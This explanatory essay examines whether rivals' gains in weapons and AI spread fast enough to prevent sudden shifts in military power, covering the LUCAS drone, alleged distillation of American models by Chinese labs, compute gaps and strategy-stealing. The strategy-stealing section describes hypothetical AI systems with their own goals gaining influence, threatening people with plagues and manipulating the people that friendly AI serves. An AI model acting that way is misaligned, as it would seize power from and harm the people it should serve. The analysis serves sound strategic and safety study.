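# Whether a rival's gains in capability can be used to defeat it, and whether this prevents sudden shifts in military power

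## The argument that shared gains prevent sudden shifts in power

Military rivals rarely keep an improvement to themselves for long, and neither do the companies and governments that compete in artificial intelligence (AI). Others buy, steal, copy or counter it. Some writers conclude that military power cannot shift suddenly from one side to another, because whatever strengthens one side soon strengthens its opponents too. Critics of this symmetry argument reply that one large advance, used before anyone has responded, can overturn a balance that survived many smaller ones. The disagreement matters for AI because prominent people in government and industry maintain that whoever first builds a sufficiently capable system could dominate everyone else.

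A small example comes from the American attack on Iran of 28 February 2026, in which American forces used a drone modelled on Iran's own Shahed-136. The Shahed flies into its target and explodes. Iran's advantage lay largely in the price, because a Shahed costs about $35,000 and an American PAC-3 missile fired to shoot one down costs about $4 million. SpektreWorks, an Arizona company, imitated the Shahed to give American crews a practice target, then turned that target into an attack drone called the Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System, or LUCAS. *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone in Iran strikes* (Simkins, 2026) reports that LUCAS also costs around $35,000 and that the attack on Iran was its first use in combat.

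A gain here means any such improvement, whether in weapons, software, production or AI. The defender is the party that must avoid being overpowered by a gain, even if that party is planning attacks of its own. The military balance is the parties' relative ability to defeat one another, given their forces, allies and geography. A sudden shift is a change in that balance that happens faster than the losing side can respond, so a change that takes five years is sudden for a state that needs eight to react.

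A lead can be measured in discoveries or in time. If one AI project has 100 discoveries that it has not shared and another has 10, the leader is 90 discoveries ahead. It is also three years ahead if the follower needs three years to reach the leader's current position. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, in which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo corrected an earlier essay of his own, draws this distinction. It matters because when all projects make discoveries faster, a lead that stays fixed in years grows in discoveries.

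The offence-defence balance is how easy attacking is compared with defending, given the technology of the time. It can change without either side becoming stronger relative to the other. If two hostile states acquired the same new biological weapon on the same day, and neither had a vaccine, attacking would become easier for both, but the military balance between them would stay roughly the same.

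### The four premises

The clearest statement of the symmetry argument is in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019), which argues against it. Kokotajlo paraphrased a view he had heard several times from people interested in AI. They held that abrupt jumps in technology are very rare and that no single project is likely to out-innovate the rest of the world combined. They expected progress to look more like the Industrial Revolution, with many parties growing together and advances spreading through trade and theft. The front-runner would always face others that were only slightly weaker, and they would form coalitions against it.

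That runs several claims together. Pulled apart, and applied to weapons as well as AI, the argument has four premises:

- Access: the gain, or a counter to it, reaches the defender.
- Usefulness: what reaches the defender helps it about as much as the gain helps the attacker.
- Time: the defender can act on it before the attacker uses the lead.
- Proportion: a small remaining lead gives only a small military advantage.

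The argument requires a defender to have some access to its rival's system, but not to own it. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* considers a hypothetical military AI that outperforms people on average. It argues that such a system would probably have blind spots, especially when first deployed, because present systems solve hard problems but fail at elementary ones. An enemy with a strong motive could look for these blind spots even if it could not build the system itself. The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures that even a vastly superhuman AI would struggle to overcome, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). That paper also cites analysts who argue that espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

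Kokotajlo's paraphrase omits the premise of usefulness. The people he was describing seem to have taken it for granted, which is easy to do because a copied machine does the same things for its new owner as for its old one. But those things may not include defending against the original. The LUCAS drone gave the United States a cheap means of attack but not a cheap way to shoot down Shaheds, and an American battery that fires a PAC-3 at one still spends about 114 times what the Shahed cost. In AI theory, the closest idea to the usefulness premise is strategy-stealing, which holds that a party with similar resources can use a version of any strategy its rival can use.

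The time premise compares the defender's delays with the attacker's. The defender has to notice the gain, obtain it or devise a counter, produce it in quantity and train people to use it. The attacker also faces delays between a working prototype and a usable advantage. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on how AI might lead to world domination, notes that a new weapon may require physical experiments and large amounts of power, may be hard to fit into existing forces, and may fail on its first trial outside the laboratory. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, from the blog AI Prospects, makes the more general claim that technical capability rarely turns straightforwardly into strategic advantage. The attacker's delays help the defender only to the extent that the defender can respond without going through the same ones. Copying the weapon also requires factories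 and trials, but a counter may not.

The premise that people most often leave unstated is proportion, the idea that a slight inferiority in technology means only a slight inferiority in war. People assume it when they take comfort in rivals being "only slightly less powerful". If a slight inferiority in technology can mean losing the war, it is much less reassuring that rivals are only slightly behind.

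If all four premises hold, the conclusion follows. Suppose a state finishes designing a new missile in January and needs 24 months to build enough of them to win a war. The defender's spies obtain the design after 6 months, and its factories need another 15 to produce a comparable force, so its own missiles are ready in month 21. This satisfies the access and time premises. The missiles are as useful to the defender as to the attacker, which satisfies the usefulness premise, so by month 24 most of the attacker's gain has been cancelled out. The attacker still has a few months' more practice and a somewhat larger stock, but under the proportion premise this lead is worth little on the battlefield. When the attacker can first exploit its missiles, the balance of power is therefore close to what it was before anyone designed them. Both sides may be far more destructive than they were, since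 the argument concerns only their relative strength.

### What a false premise does to the argument

If the invented case is changed only so that the attacker can build enough missiles in 12 months, the attacker has a nine-month window in which the defender has the blueprints but no missiles. The time premise is then false, so the argument no longer guarantees against a sudden shift in power, even though access and usefulness are unchanged.

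The four premises are together sufficient for stability, but stability can have other causes, so the balance may not shift suddenly even if a premise fails. The missiles may be less effective than the tests suggested, or the defender may have allies or older weapons that are good enough. In the real case, if the United States had never copied the Shahed or found a cheaper way to stop it, the access premise would have failed outright for that gain. Iran would have kept a very favourable cost ratio, but American aircraft and missiles could still have struck its airfields and command posts.

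The strong form of the symmetry argument claims that sudden shifts cannot happen. This requires its premises to hold for every gain, including gains nobody has made yet, so a critic needs only one exception to refute it. A long record of rivals catching up makes the next catch-up more likely, but it cannot rule out an exception.

Such an exception would probably be large, secret or quickly used. A defender cannot begin to respond to a secret gain until it learns of it. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* distinguishes public capabilities, which a state can reveal and still use, from covert ones, which lose their value once others know of them. Nuclear weapons are public in this sense, and threatening to use them can be enough to make an opponent back down. A drone swarm that an AI company had built in secret would be covert, because it would lose its value once the state knew about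 it. The essay adds that covert capabilities tend to do more harm, because their owner can benefit from them only by using them.

If a technology is improving fast enough, a follower that is only a little behind in time can be far behind in capability. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee whose essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) was widely read in Washington, thought it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" in an intelligence explosion, a process in which better AI speeds up the making of still better AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes the passage in its account of how a small lead might become impossible to close. In this scenario, the defender gets everything the attacker has and finds it just as useful, but gets it a few months too late. Kokotajlo's own reply to the symmetry argument was that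 a leading project could hoard its discoveries long enough to gain such a lead, though he later withdrew part of that reply.

Even people who expect gradual progress accept some of this. The AI researcher Paul Christiano commented in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He agreed that very fast changes in capability would give someone a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He also described how a sudden shift could happen without a secret weapon. The importance of different resources might change abruptly, so that a company with 0.01% of the world's resources had 90% after the revaluation. Christiano thought this was fairly unlikely and that clearer communication would make it even less likely, because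 the danger depends on others failing to see the change coming. His argument supports the time premise, but it assumes that defenders are paying attention.

### A changed balance, a won war and world domination

Arguments about sudden shifts in power often conflate three outcomes of very different size. One party may become stronger relative to another, become strong enough to win a particular war, or gain a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom introduced the last term in 2014 for technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) treat such an advantage as the goal that makes an AI race a race. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as proficient as the most competent people in every cognitive domain.) They point out that without a decisive strategic advantage,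 the winner cannot dominate the other nations combined, and the losers may catch up in time.

Being much stronger than an opponent does not guarantee getting one's way. Mateusz, in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, all of which he counts as failures although the United States was by every measure more powerful than its opponents. In Iraq, however, American forces defeated the regular army within weeks in 2003, then failed to settle the country's politics. The record is therefore evidence that victory may not lead to lasting control, but it provides little evidence about whether a superior army wins battles. Mateusz also cites the people of North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, who have stone-age technology and have repelled every attempt at contact. This is weaker evidence, as he partly concedes, because no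 industrial state has much to gain from subduing them.

Mateusz also describes an intermediate case that is easy to miss in discussions of domination. The United States might become strong enough to be sure of eventually defeating a large coalition, but still suffer sizable losses and be unable to impose its values without sacrificing more than it was willing to. This would be a catastrophe for the coalition, but the United States would not have a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

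The first years of the atomic bomb show how much the three outcomes can differ. Participants in Grace's reading group disagreed about what the American monopoly had made possible. One held that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its first few bombs and quickly building more. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing a very large part of its territory and army, and most of its manufacturing, in 1941 and 1942, and that the ruin of a few more cities would not have crippled it. Neither disputed that the bomb had changed the balance of power. Grace added that even if the country could have dominated the world, a small group within it would have struggled to do so, a distinction that matters when the leader is a company.

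Whether a strategic advantage is decisive depends on the circumstances. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, notes that a technology that would have allowed someone to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, when it would have to overcome nuclear retaliation, among other things. A decisive strategic advantage is also an ability, which its holder may choose not to use or may try to use and fail. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* departs from Bostrom on this, and counts an advantage as decisive only if its holder could plausibly bring itself to use it. Under that stricter definition, a disease that would kill 99% of humanity might be decisive for a terrorist group and useless to a democracy. A lasting advantage need not be military. RAND, the American policy research organisation, uses the term "decisive economic advantage"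 for an early lead in AGI that reinforces itself until rivals can no longer catch up through policy or competition, as opposed to a temporary head start.

If the symmetry argument is sound, it rules out sudden changes in the balance of military power, and therefore any sudden route to the two larger outcomes. Showing that world domination is out of reach, however, would still leave open whether one state could suddenly become able to defeat another.

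### Who takes which side on AI

Amadori and colleagues divide expert opinion on AI into doctrines, two of which bear on this dispute. Under the dominance doctrine, the first party to develop sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power, because its lead in AI research widens by itself and it can turn that lead into new weapons. They illustrate this doctrine with statements by Aschenbrenner, by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, and by Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, who compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work, but deny that it will produce military technology that would let one party defeat all others. A third group expects AI to escape human control, in which case no state wins.

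Arguments against a lasting lead appear in more than one debate about AI. In the debate over how quickly AI will overtake people, the economist Robin Hanson first argued for gradual change, and Christiano later took over that role, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts. In the debate over regulation, *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes what it calls the durable lead assumption, arguing that advantages in AI erode quickly as computation becomes more efficient and methods spread. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise question whether the winner of an AI race could dominate the losers. A year later, writing with Matthew Rendall, they accepted that an intelligence explosion could give one state a decisive advantage. The two positions are compatible, and both papers oppose racing.

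Hardly anyone in this debate claims that the symmetry argument rules out sudden shifts in power. Christiano, its most prominent source, put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. He also agreed, in a remark quoted in Kokotajlo's review, that a major power might pull ahead of the others in technology and eventually "be able to win a war handily", and that this would tend to take less and less time as progress accelerates. He doubted that smaller parties, such as companies, could do the same.

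## How a rival's improvement can be turned against it

The access premise held easily for the Shahed because the drone is mechanically simple and, by 2026, Russia had left the wreckage of thousands of them across Ukraine. Stealth fighters and frontier AI models (those among the most capable at the time) are harder cases, each for different reasons.

### Routes by which a gain spreads

Watching a rival takes little effort but often reveals little. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, who study military technology, argued in War on the Rocks that people can't tell much about how well a new drone works from its outward shape. Outsiders can study an AI model more closely than an aircraft, because anyone who pays for access can question it at length, and companies publish some of their methods. But outsiders still don't see the training data or the failed experiments that preceded the model.

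Spies can supply some of what observers miss, as Soviet agents did with the atomic bomb. How much a theft is worth depends on what the thief takes. Someone who steals the blueprint of a jet engine still has to build the engine. An AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers set during training, which fit on a few disks. A thief who copied them and had enough chips could run the model without any of the skills that went into training it.

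Owners also sell their gains or give them away. In 2014 a witness told a commission of the US Congress that Chinese weapons had improved because China had become better at manufacturing and could get foreign components and technology through ordinary commerce and espionage (USCC, *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*). In AI the nearest equivalent is the open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Rivals get the finished model but usually not the means of making the next one. None of the sixteen notable open releases examined in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) included the full recipe for the training data.

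A rival may also need only to learn that something can be done. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before answering, but hid its raw reasoning from users. The following January, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which also reasons at length. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts the delay at 130 days. DeepSeek's researchers described training R1 by rewarding it for correct answers on problems where a computer can check the result. If that account is complete, OpenAI's main contribution to R1 was showing that longer reasoning was worth pursuing.

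American security agencies say this account is incomplete because DeepSeek also relied on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The follower sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and, where it can, the reasoning behind them, discards the bad ones, and trains its own model to produce the rest, all without obtaining the stronger model's weights. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024. They say the companies got around regional restrictions through a grey market of resellers called "transfer stations", and saved money by buying premium subscriptions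 in bulk and sharing them among developers.

Distillation may also be fast. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3. According to Raschka's dates, Fable 5 was publicly available by 9 June 2026. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot was promoting K3 at a Shanghai conference on 17 July. If the agencies are right, part of Anthropic's gain reached a competitor's product in under six weeks.

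### How much distillation explains

The agencies call distillation the core of the six companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". Nobody has published a measurement to confirm or refute this. Anthropic has separately attributed campaigns against its Claude models to seven Chinese labs, but neither its figures nor the agencies' advisory measures how much distillation contributes to China's wider AI sector, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes.

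The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, and R1 had been available since January 2025. They could have contributed to later versions of DeepSeek's models, but not to the original R1. DeepSeek's researchers told the journal *Nature* in 2025 that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples copied from OpenAI, although the web pages used to train its base model contained some AI-written text.

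DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so billions of tokens from American models would be a small fraction of such a model's training data. But developers tend to use distilled answers late in training, when a modest amount of good material can change a model's behaviour a great deal, so the token count alone doesn't show how much distillation helped. Distillation most likely helped companies that could already train strong models catch up sooner, and would have helped other companies much less.

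Distillation also works only on models that the follower can query. A company can prevent it by keeping its best model for internal use, and one that sells access can make the model's answers less useful for training. The agencies recommend that American companies "subtly alter responses" to customers they suspect of distillation. A follower that relies on a rival's answers to develop its own models would then be training on data that the rival had deliberately made worse.

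### Using a gain against its owner without copying it

That recommendation fits a wider pattern that the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider calls the capability/vulnerability paradox. Digital technology makes armed forces more capable, so they come to depend on it, and an enemy that can disable their satellites, networks or data may hurt them more than it could have hurt a less advanced force. Schneider's main concern is that this gives each side a reason to strike first. For the access premise, the important point is that the defender needs only a way to reach the technology its rival depends on, not the technology itself.

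A military can exploit a rival's new equipment without copying it. From 1943, many Royal Air Force bombers carried Monica, a rear-facing radar that warned of approaching fighters. The Germans built Flensburg, a receiver that picked up Monica's signal, which German night fighters used to find the bombers. The British discovered this only in July 1944, when a German fighter carrying Flensburg landed in England by mistake. They then removed Monica from their bombers.

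An attack of this kind normally returns the rival to roughly where it was before the gain, but it can leave the rival worse off if older skills have lapsed. The US Naval Academy, which had stopped teaching navigation by the stars, resumed in 2015, partly because the navy feared losing satellite navigation in a war. A military that relied on AI for planning or targeting would depend on its data centres, their power supply and its links to them. It would also depend on the model's judgement, which may have the blind spots that Perry World House expects. An enemy could gain less by exploiting these weaknesses if the military had kept a way of working without AI. If a state uses AI only to design better missiles, an enemy has far fewer such weaknesses to exploit once the missiles are in service.

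The strategist Edward Luttwak gives a more general reason to expect counters. In *Strategy* (1987) he argued that war follows a paradoxical logic because the opponent reacts. An enemy adapts to a successful weapon, whereas a river doesn't adapt to a successful bridge design. The more the weapon's owner relies on it, the more effort the enemy puts into defeating it. A less successful weapon can stay useful for longer because nobody has bothered to counter it. In Ukraine, drones and the jamming used against them have gone through many rounds of adaptation.

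Counters can also be much cheaper than the weapons they threaten. In an interview with the Gillis, Gady (2019) compared the aircraft carrier USS Gerald R. Ford, which cost over $13 billion, with long-range anti-ship missiles, which cost between a couple of hundred thousand dollars and a little over a million each. For the price of the ship, China could buy more than 10,000 missiles. Mauro Gilli accepted the point but answered that each side can impose costs on the other. The American B-1 bomber forced the Soviet Union to spend heavily on air defences, money it could otherwise have put into offensive weapons. He added that China was building carriers of its own, which would be odd if it thought its missiles had made them obsolete. But China may want carriers for use against countries that have no such missiles, which weakens this argument.

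Luttwak's paradoxical logic is good evidence against lasting dominance by any one weapon. It is weaker evidence against sudden shifts, because the enemy reacts after seeing what the weapon can do. If the weapon's first use decides the war, that reaction comes too late.

### What makes weapons hard to copy

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) makes the main academic case against easy copying. Before the First World War, Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's revolutionary *Dreadnought*. A century later, China had far more help, including foreign investment, trade and large-scale cyber espionage, but struggled to match American stealth fighters. Gilli and Gilli argue that weapons have become so much more complex that they are now harder to copy, even though globalisation has helped technology spread.

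The Gillis gave Gady examples of what this involves. Stolen designs may be out of date or leave out how the parts fit together, and a tiny fault can destroy a modern weapon. The fault might be an impurity in a turbine blade, a slight change in the chemistry of a rubber seal, or too much chloroform in the water used to rinse a weld. Even a perfect part can corrode early because of the metal next to it. Engineers learn to avoid such faults through years of practice, and much of what they know is tacit, meaning nobody has written it down. They quote the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, who wrote that this helps the leader because "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen".

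The Gillis' main example was the jet engine. China had worked on fighter engines since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on them in the decade before a 2019 interview in which Mauro Gilli said that its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests. Two years later, J-20 stealth fighters with Chinese-built engines flew in public at the Zhuhai air show. The barrier had delayed China but not stopped it. The Gillis say that imitation has become much harder, not impossible.

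Two further points suggest that copying is not hopeless. Robert Farley noted in The Diplomat (2019) that the Gillis say little about the arms trade, through which even great powers legally acquire advanced technology. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) concluded that China's military gained most of its current capabilities by absorbing technology from elsewhere. China may have failed for decades to copy the best engine and still become a much stronger military power by copying less demanding technology.

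A state that has the weapon may still be unable to use it well. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of an innovation depends on how much money it takes to adopt and how much an armed force has to reorganise to use it. Innovations that are expensive but fit existing organisations tend to spread to rich states, including those that were already strong. Innovations that require new careers, training and habits can favour newcomers, which have fewer established units that might resist the change. Aircraft carriers require a great deal of both money and reorganisation, and few navies have mastered them.

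Officials and experts interviewed for *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, often expected the same of AI. One of them, Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, said that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on "the assimilation process". He compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a man at a feast with his jaw wired shut. Trouble absorbing AI can keep a defender from using a model it has copied, as well as the leader from turning a better model into a better army.

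The statistical evidence gives a different impression from Gillis's cases. Schmid (2017), in *The Diffusion of Military Technology*, examined about 17,700 inventions, 2,112 of them military, that 35 organisations with large military patent portfolios had patented between 2006 and 2010. Schmid counted how often later patents cited each invention, controlling for factors such as the number of technical fields it covered. The military patents received about as many citations as the civilian ones, with no statistically significant difference, although most scholars had expected secrecy, export controls and the peculiar habits of defence contractors to slow the spread of military technology.

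Patent citations are only loosely connected to whether an enemy can copy a weapon. A state's most valuable secrets do not appear in public patents. A citation shows that an inventor built on earlier work, but the inventor may well have worked for the same company that produced it. Schmid also counted citations only in patents filed in the United States, Germany, Japan and Britain or through the European and international systems, so Chinese or Russian engineers who borrowed an idea and patented the result only at home would not show up. The study is better evidence about the knowledge behind weapons than about finished weapons. Schmid suggests that military research may spread despite the barriers because so much of it produces general-purpose technologies, such as computers and satellite communications. AI is also general-purpose, and companies develop most of it for commercial customers,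 so rivals have many more ways to get access to it than to a fighter engine.

### How far Chinese and open-weight models trail

For AI, the delay can be measured roughly. Raschka counted the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as well as each open-weight model to the day that open-weight model's weights became public. Several of the main releases since 2024 were two to six months behind. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and it had grown to 93 days by 3 December because no better open-weight model had appeared. Mozilla reports a longer-run average of about four months, from the research group Epoch AI.

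Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so these figures also roughly indicate how far China trails the United States. The match is imperfect because some Chinese companies keep their best models closed and some American companies publish theirs. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in early December, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, about three months further back than Kimi K3.1 Pro. All such comparisons leave out unreleased models that the leading companies use internally, so the true gap between the best American and Chinese systems could be larger or smaller.

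Choosing the tests is difficult too. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging several years of models by one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects what people found hard when they wrote it. A general score can also hide large differences between skills. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure when its weights came out. It did far worse in a joint British and American evaluation of its cyber skills, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), scoring 32.2% overall against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to Shen.

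Hacking ability matters more to a military comparison than most of what a general score measures, and open-weight models seem to lag further behind closed ones in hacking than they do overall. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking skill, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the gap at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports a later test on three simulated networks, in which K3.1 Pro did about as well as a model that Anthropic had released in June.

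On this evidence, the access premise holds fairly well for AI models. Rivals have caught up with the leading companies' products within about half a year. Washington is trying to lengthen that delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, describes the government and the American labs moving in November 2026 to block smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation simultaneously, and depicts the American lead growing to nine months, up from three to six.

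### Having a model and having the computers to run it

Once a company has a model, it can copy the file at almost no cost. But each copy needs chips to run, and China has far fewer of them. One of its largest AI data centres is Huawei's at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could draw, then uses that figure and Huawei's chip sales to estimate how many chips they held. The estimate is the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and even the top of the range would be only about an eighth.

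If Huawei and SpaceX had the same model, SpaceX could run about 14 copies at Colossus 2 for every copy Huawei could run at Horinger. This difference would matter a great deal for searching all of a country's software for flaws or running thousands of research projects at once, but it would hardly matter for finding one serious flaw in an enemy's software, because a single copy may be enough.

More computing power can also make each copy more capable. Pruet and colleagues note that since the reasoning breakthrough of autumn 2024, models have been able to use more computation to solve many problems they get wrong when they answer quickly. Two states with identical weights could therefore have AI of different ability. A test that gives every model the same amount of computation would not reveal this difference.

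A comparison of the largest sites may overstate the national gap, since China could spread its chips over more places. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, gives the United States about 75% of the world's AI cluster performance in May 2025 and China 15%, a ratio of five to one. The gap in chip production is larger. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, each about a seventh as powerful as Nvidia's B300, for roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power in total. They expect Huawei to remain around four years behind until 2030. Nvidia sells to much of the world, so these production figures don't directly compare the two countries, but they do mean China cannot close the gap with its own chips any time soon.

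Chinese companies have made up part of the shortfall by renting foreign computing power. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that the foreign cloud computing available to China in 2026 is equivalent to a million H100s, about twelve times what Horinger holds, and is projected to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. In peacetime, rented chips are as good as owned ones for training a model. In a war, or a crisis that seemed likely to lead to one, the foreign owners could cut China off, and China would have to run its models on the chips it had at home.

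## Whether the same capability helps the defender as much as the attacker

Even if a defender overcame these obstacles and had its rival's best model, with as many chips to run it on, the model might still help the attacker more. Copying the Shahed, for example, did not help American crews shoot Shaheds down. Anyone who relies on the usefulness premise needs a reason to think such cases are exceptions, and one possible reason comes from the mathematics of board games.

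### Strategy-stealing

In gomoku, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and the first to get five in a row wins. Having an extra stone never hurts a player. Suppose the second player had a strategy that guaranteed a win. The first player could place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and then follow that strategy. If the strategy required a stone where the extra one stood, the first player could place another stone anywhere. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player cannot have such a strategy.

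The strategy-stealing proof works only if both players have the same moves available and an extra move is never a disadvantage. The second condition fails in chess, where every legal move sometimes makes a player's position worse. Go usually gives the second player bonus points, so the two sides are not in the same position. The first player uses a strategy that the second player could have had, but the proof doesn't show what that strategy is. Its guarantee also covers only the player who moves first, whereas a defender responding to an attack moves second.

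In 2019 Christiano used the same name for a looser idea about AI. He imagined that people controlled 99% of the world's resources and that AI systems with their own goals controlled the other 1%. People could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI systems. If every group could gain influence as effectively as those systems, by symmetry each should end up with about as much, and people would keep about 99% of the influence over the future. The groups would need what Christiano called flexible influence, such as money or computers, which they could later use for whatever they chose. If a hostile AI got rich by trading shares, an AI that served people could trade the same way and pay the profits to them.

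Christiano took the argument about the 99 groups from the researcher Jessica Taylor. Her theorems cover only games in which the players' payoffs add up to a fixed total, so they do not apply directly to war, which can leave everyone worse off.

Christiano also listed eleven ways in which his assumption could fail. He thought the most important was that people might learn to build powerful AI without learning to make it serve them. Building one would then be a good strategy only for someone who shared its goals. People also depend on food and working ecosystems, so an AI could threaten them with a plague and they could not make an equivalent threat. An AI that didn't care whether the world survived could take risks that people would not, or bargain by threatening to destroy everything. It might also manipulate the people whose wishes a friendly AI was trying to follow. Some ideologies may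 be easier to spread than others, and parties with simple goals might cooperate more easily. An AI that used all its resources to gain influence could also outgrow people who used a tenth of theirs that way. The other three possibilities were that values would drift between generations, that institutions would pursue their own aims, and that simulated civilisations would complicate the analysis.

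Christiano concluded that the assumption is not really true but is close enough to be a good starting point. Some readers found his list of the ways it fails more convincing than his conclusion. Several of these failures matter less between two states, because both have populations to feed. But states can differ in how much they have to lose and how much risk they accept. For example, a dictator willing to lose a city can make threats that an elected government could not copy convincingly.

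### Moves that are useless to copy

One critic of Christiano's essay imagined a duel in which the slower gunman plans to keep up by copying his opponent. He learns that the winning strategy is to shoot first only after the bullet has hit him. Even with equal reflexes, he would lose if he waited to see what the other man did. Similarly, a Go player who mirrors the opponent's moves is always one move behind.

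Another reader replied that this misunderstands the assumption, which is only that if one side has a good strategy, the other side has some equally good strategy, not that it should copy its opponent. For example, either gunman could have shot first.

The reply is right about what Christiano meant, but it offers a defender little protection. The equally good strategy may be one the defender refuses to use, such as attacking in peacetime, or one it needed to start years earlier, such as moving its command posts underground. The defender also has to know that it has an enemy. A group with 1% of the world's resources could prepare a disabling strike in secret, and everyone else would not know whom to target. Strategy-stealing therefore gives some reason to expect two equally equipped sides to have equal chances before either moves, but no reason to expect equal results afterwards. Nuclear powers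 try to solve this problem by keeping forces that can survive a first strike and hit back.

### Whether attack and defence need the same knowledge

People can easily confuse strategy-stealing with the claim that attackers and defenders need the same knowledge. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* applies this claim to AI, arguing that an AI needs broadly all the capabilities of a hostile AI to protect people from it indefinitely, so a weak AI could not defend people against a strong one. Hackers and security engineers, for example, both have to understand operating systems and networks and search for flaws. Police who confront armed terrorists have to be able to win a gunfight, but they also need skills that the terrorists can do without, such as tracking suspects.

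Even if this is true, what a defender needs may not be enough. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives a biological example. An AI that is very good at predicting how proteins behave may not easily find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker AI. In that case, the better model would help the defender less than the weaker one helped the attacker, because designing a toxin is a different problem from finding a cure for it.

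The essay on the symmetry thesis also describes an exception that favours defenders. Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, can rule out a whole category of flaws, so a defender doesn't always have to find them one at a time. This helps because a defender has to make sure there are no flaws, while an attacker needs to find only one. Formal verification also takes very different skills from hacking. Where such general countermeasures exist, a defender may be safe from an attacker whose abilities it does not have.

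### Attack first, defence later

The same capability can help attackers when both sides have a little of it and defenders when both have a lot. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied what happens when both sides in a conflict increase their investment together. Their first example is a border wall. An invader can go around a half-built wall, so finishing it makes it far more than twice as useful. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France would plausibly have fared notably better if both countries had spent twice as much.

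Their model of an invasion quantifies this. Suppose an attacker could break through at any of ten places, and at most one unit of troops can usefully fight at each. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. The attacker sends one full unit to each of as many places as it can. Defenders have cover, so each unit of defenders stops two units of attackers. If each side has one unit, the defender has a tenth of a unit at each place, which stops a fifth of the attacking unit, and 0.8 units break through. If each side has two or three units, 1.2 break through. With four units each, 0.8 break through, and with five, none do.

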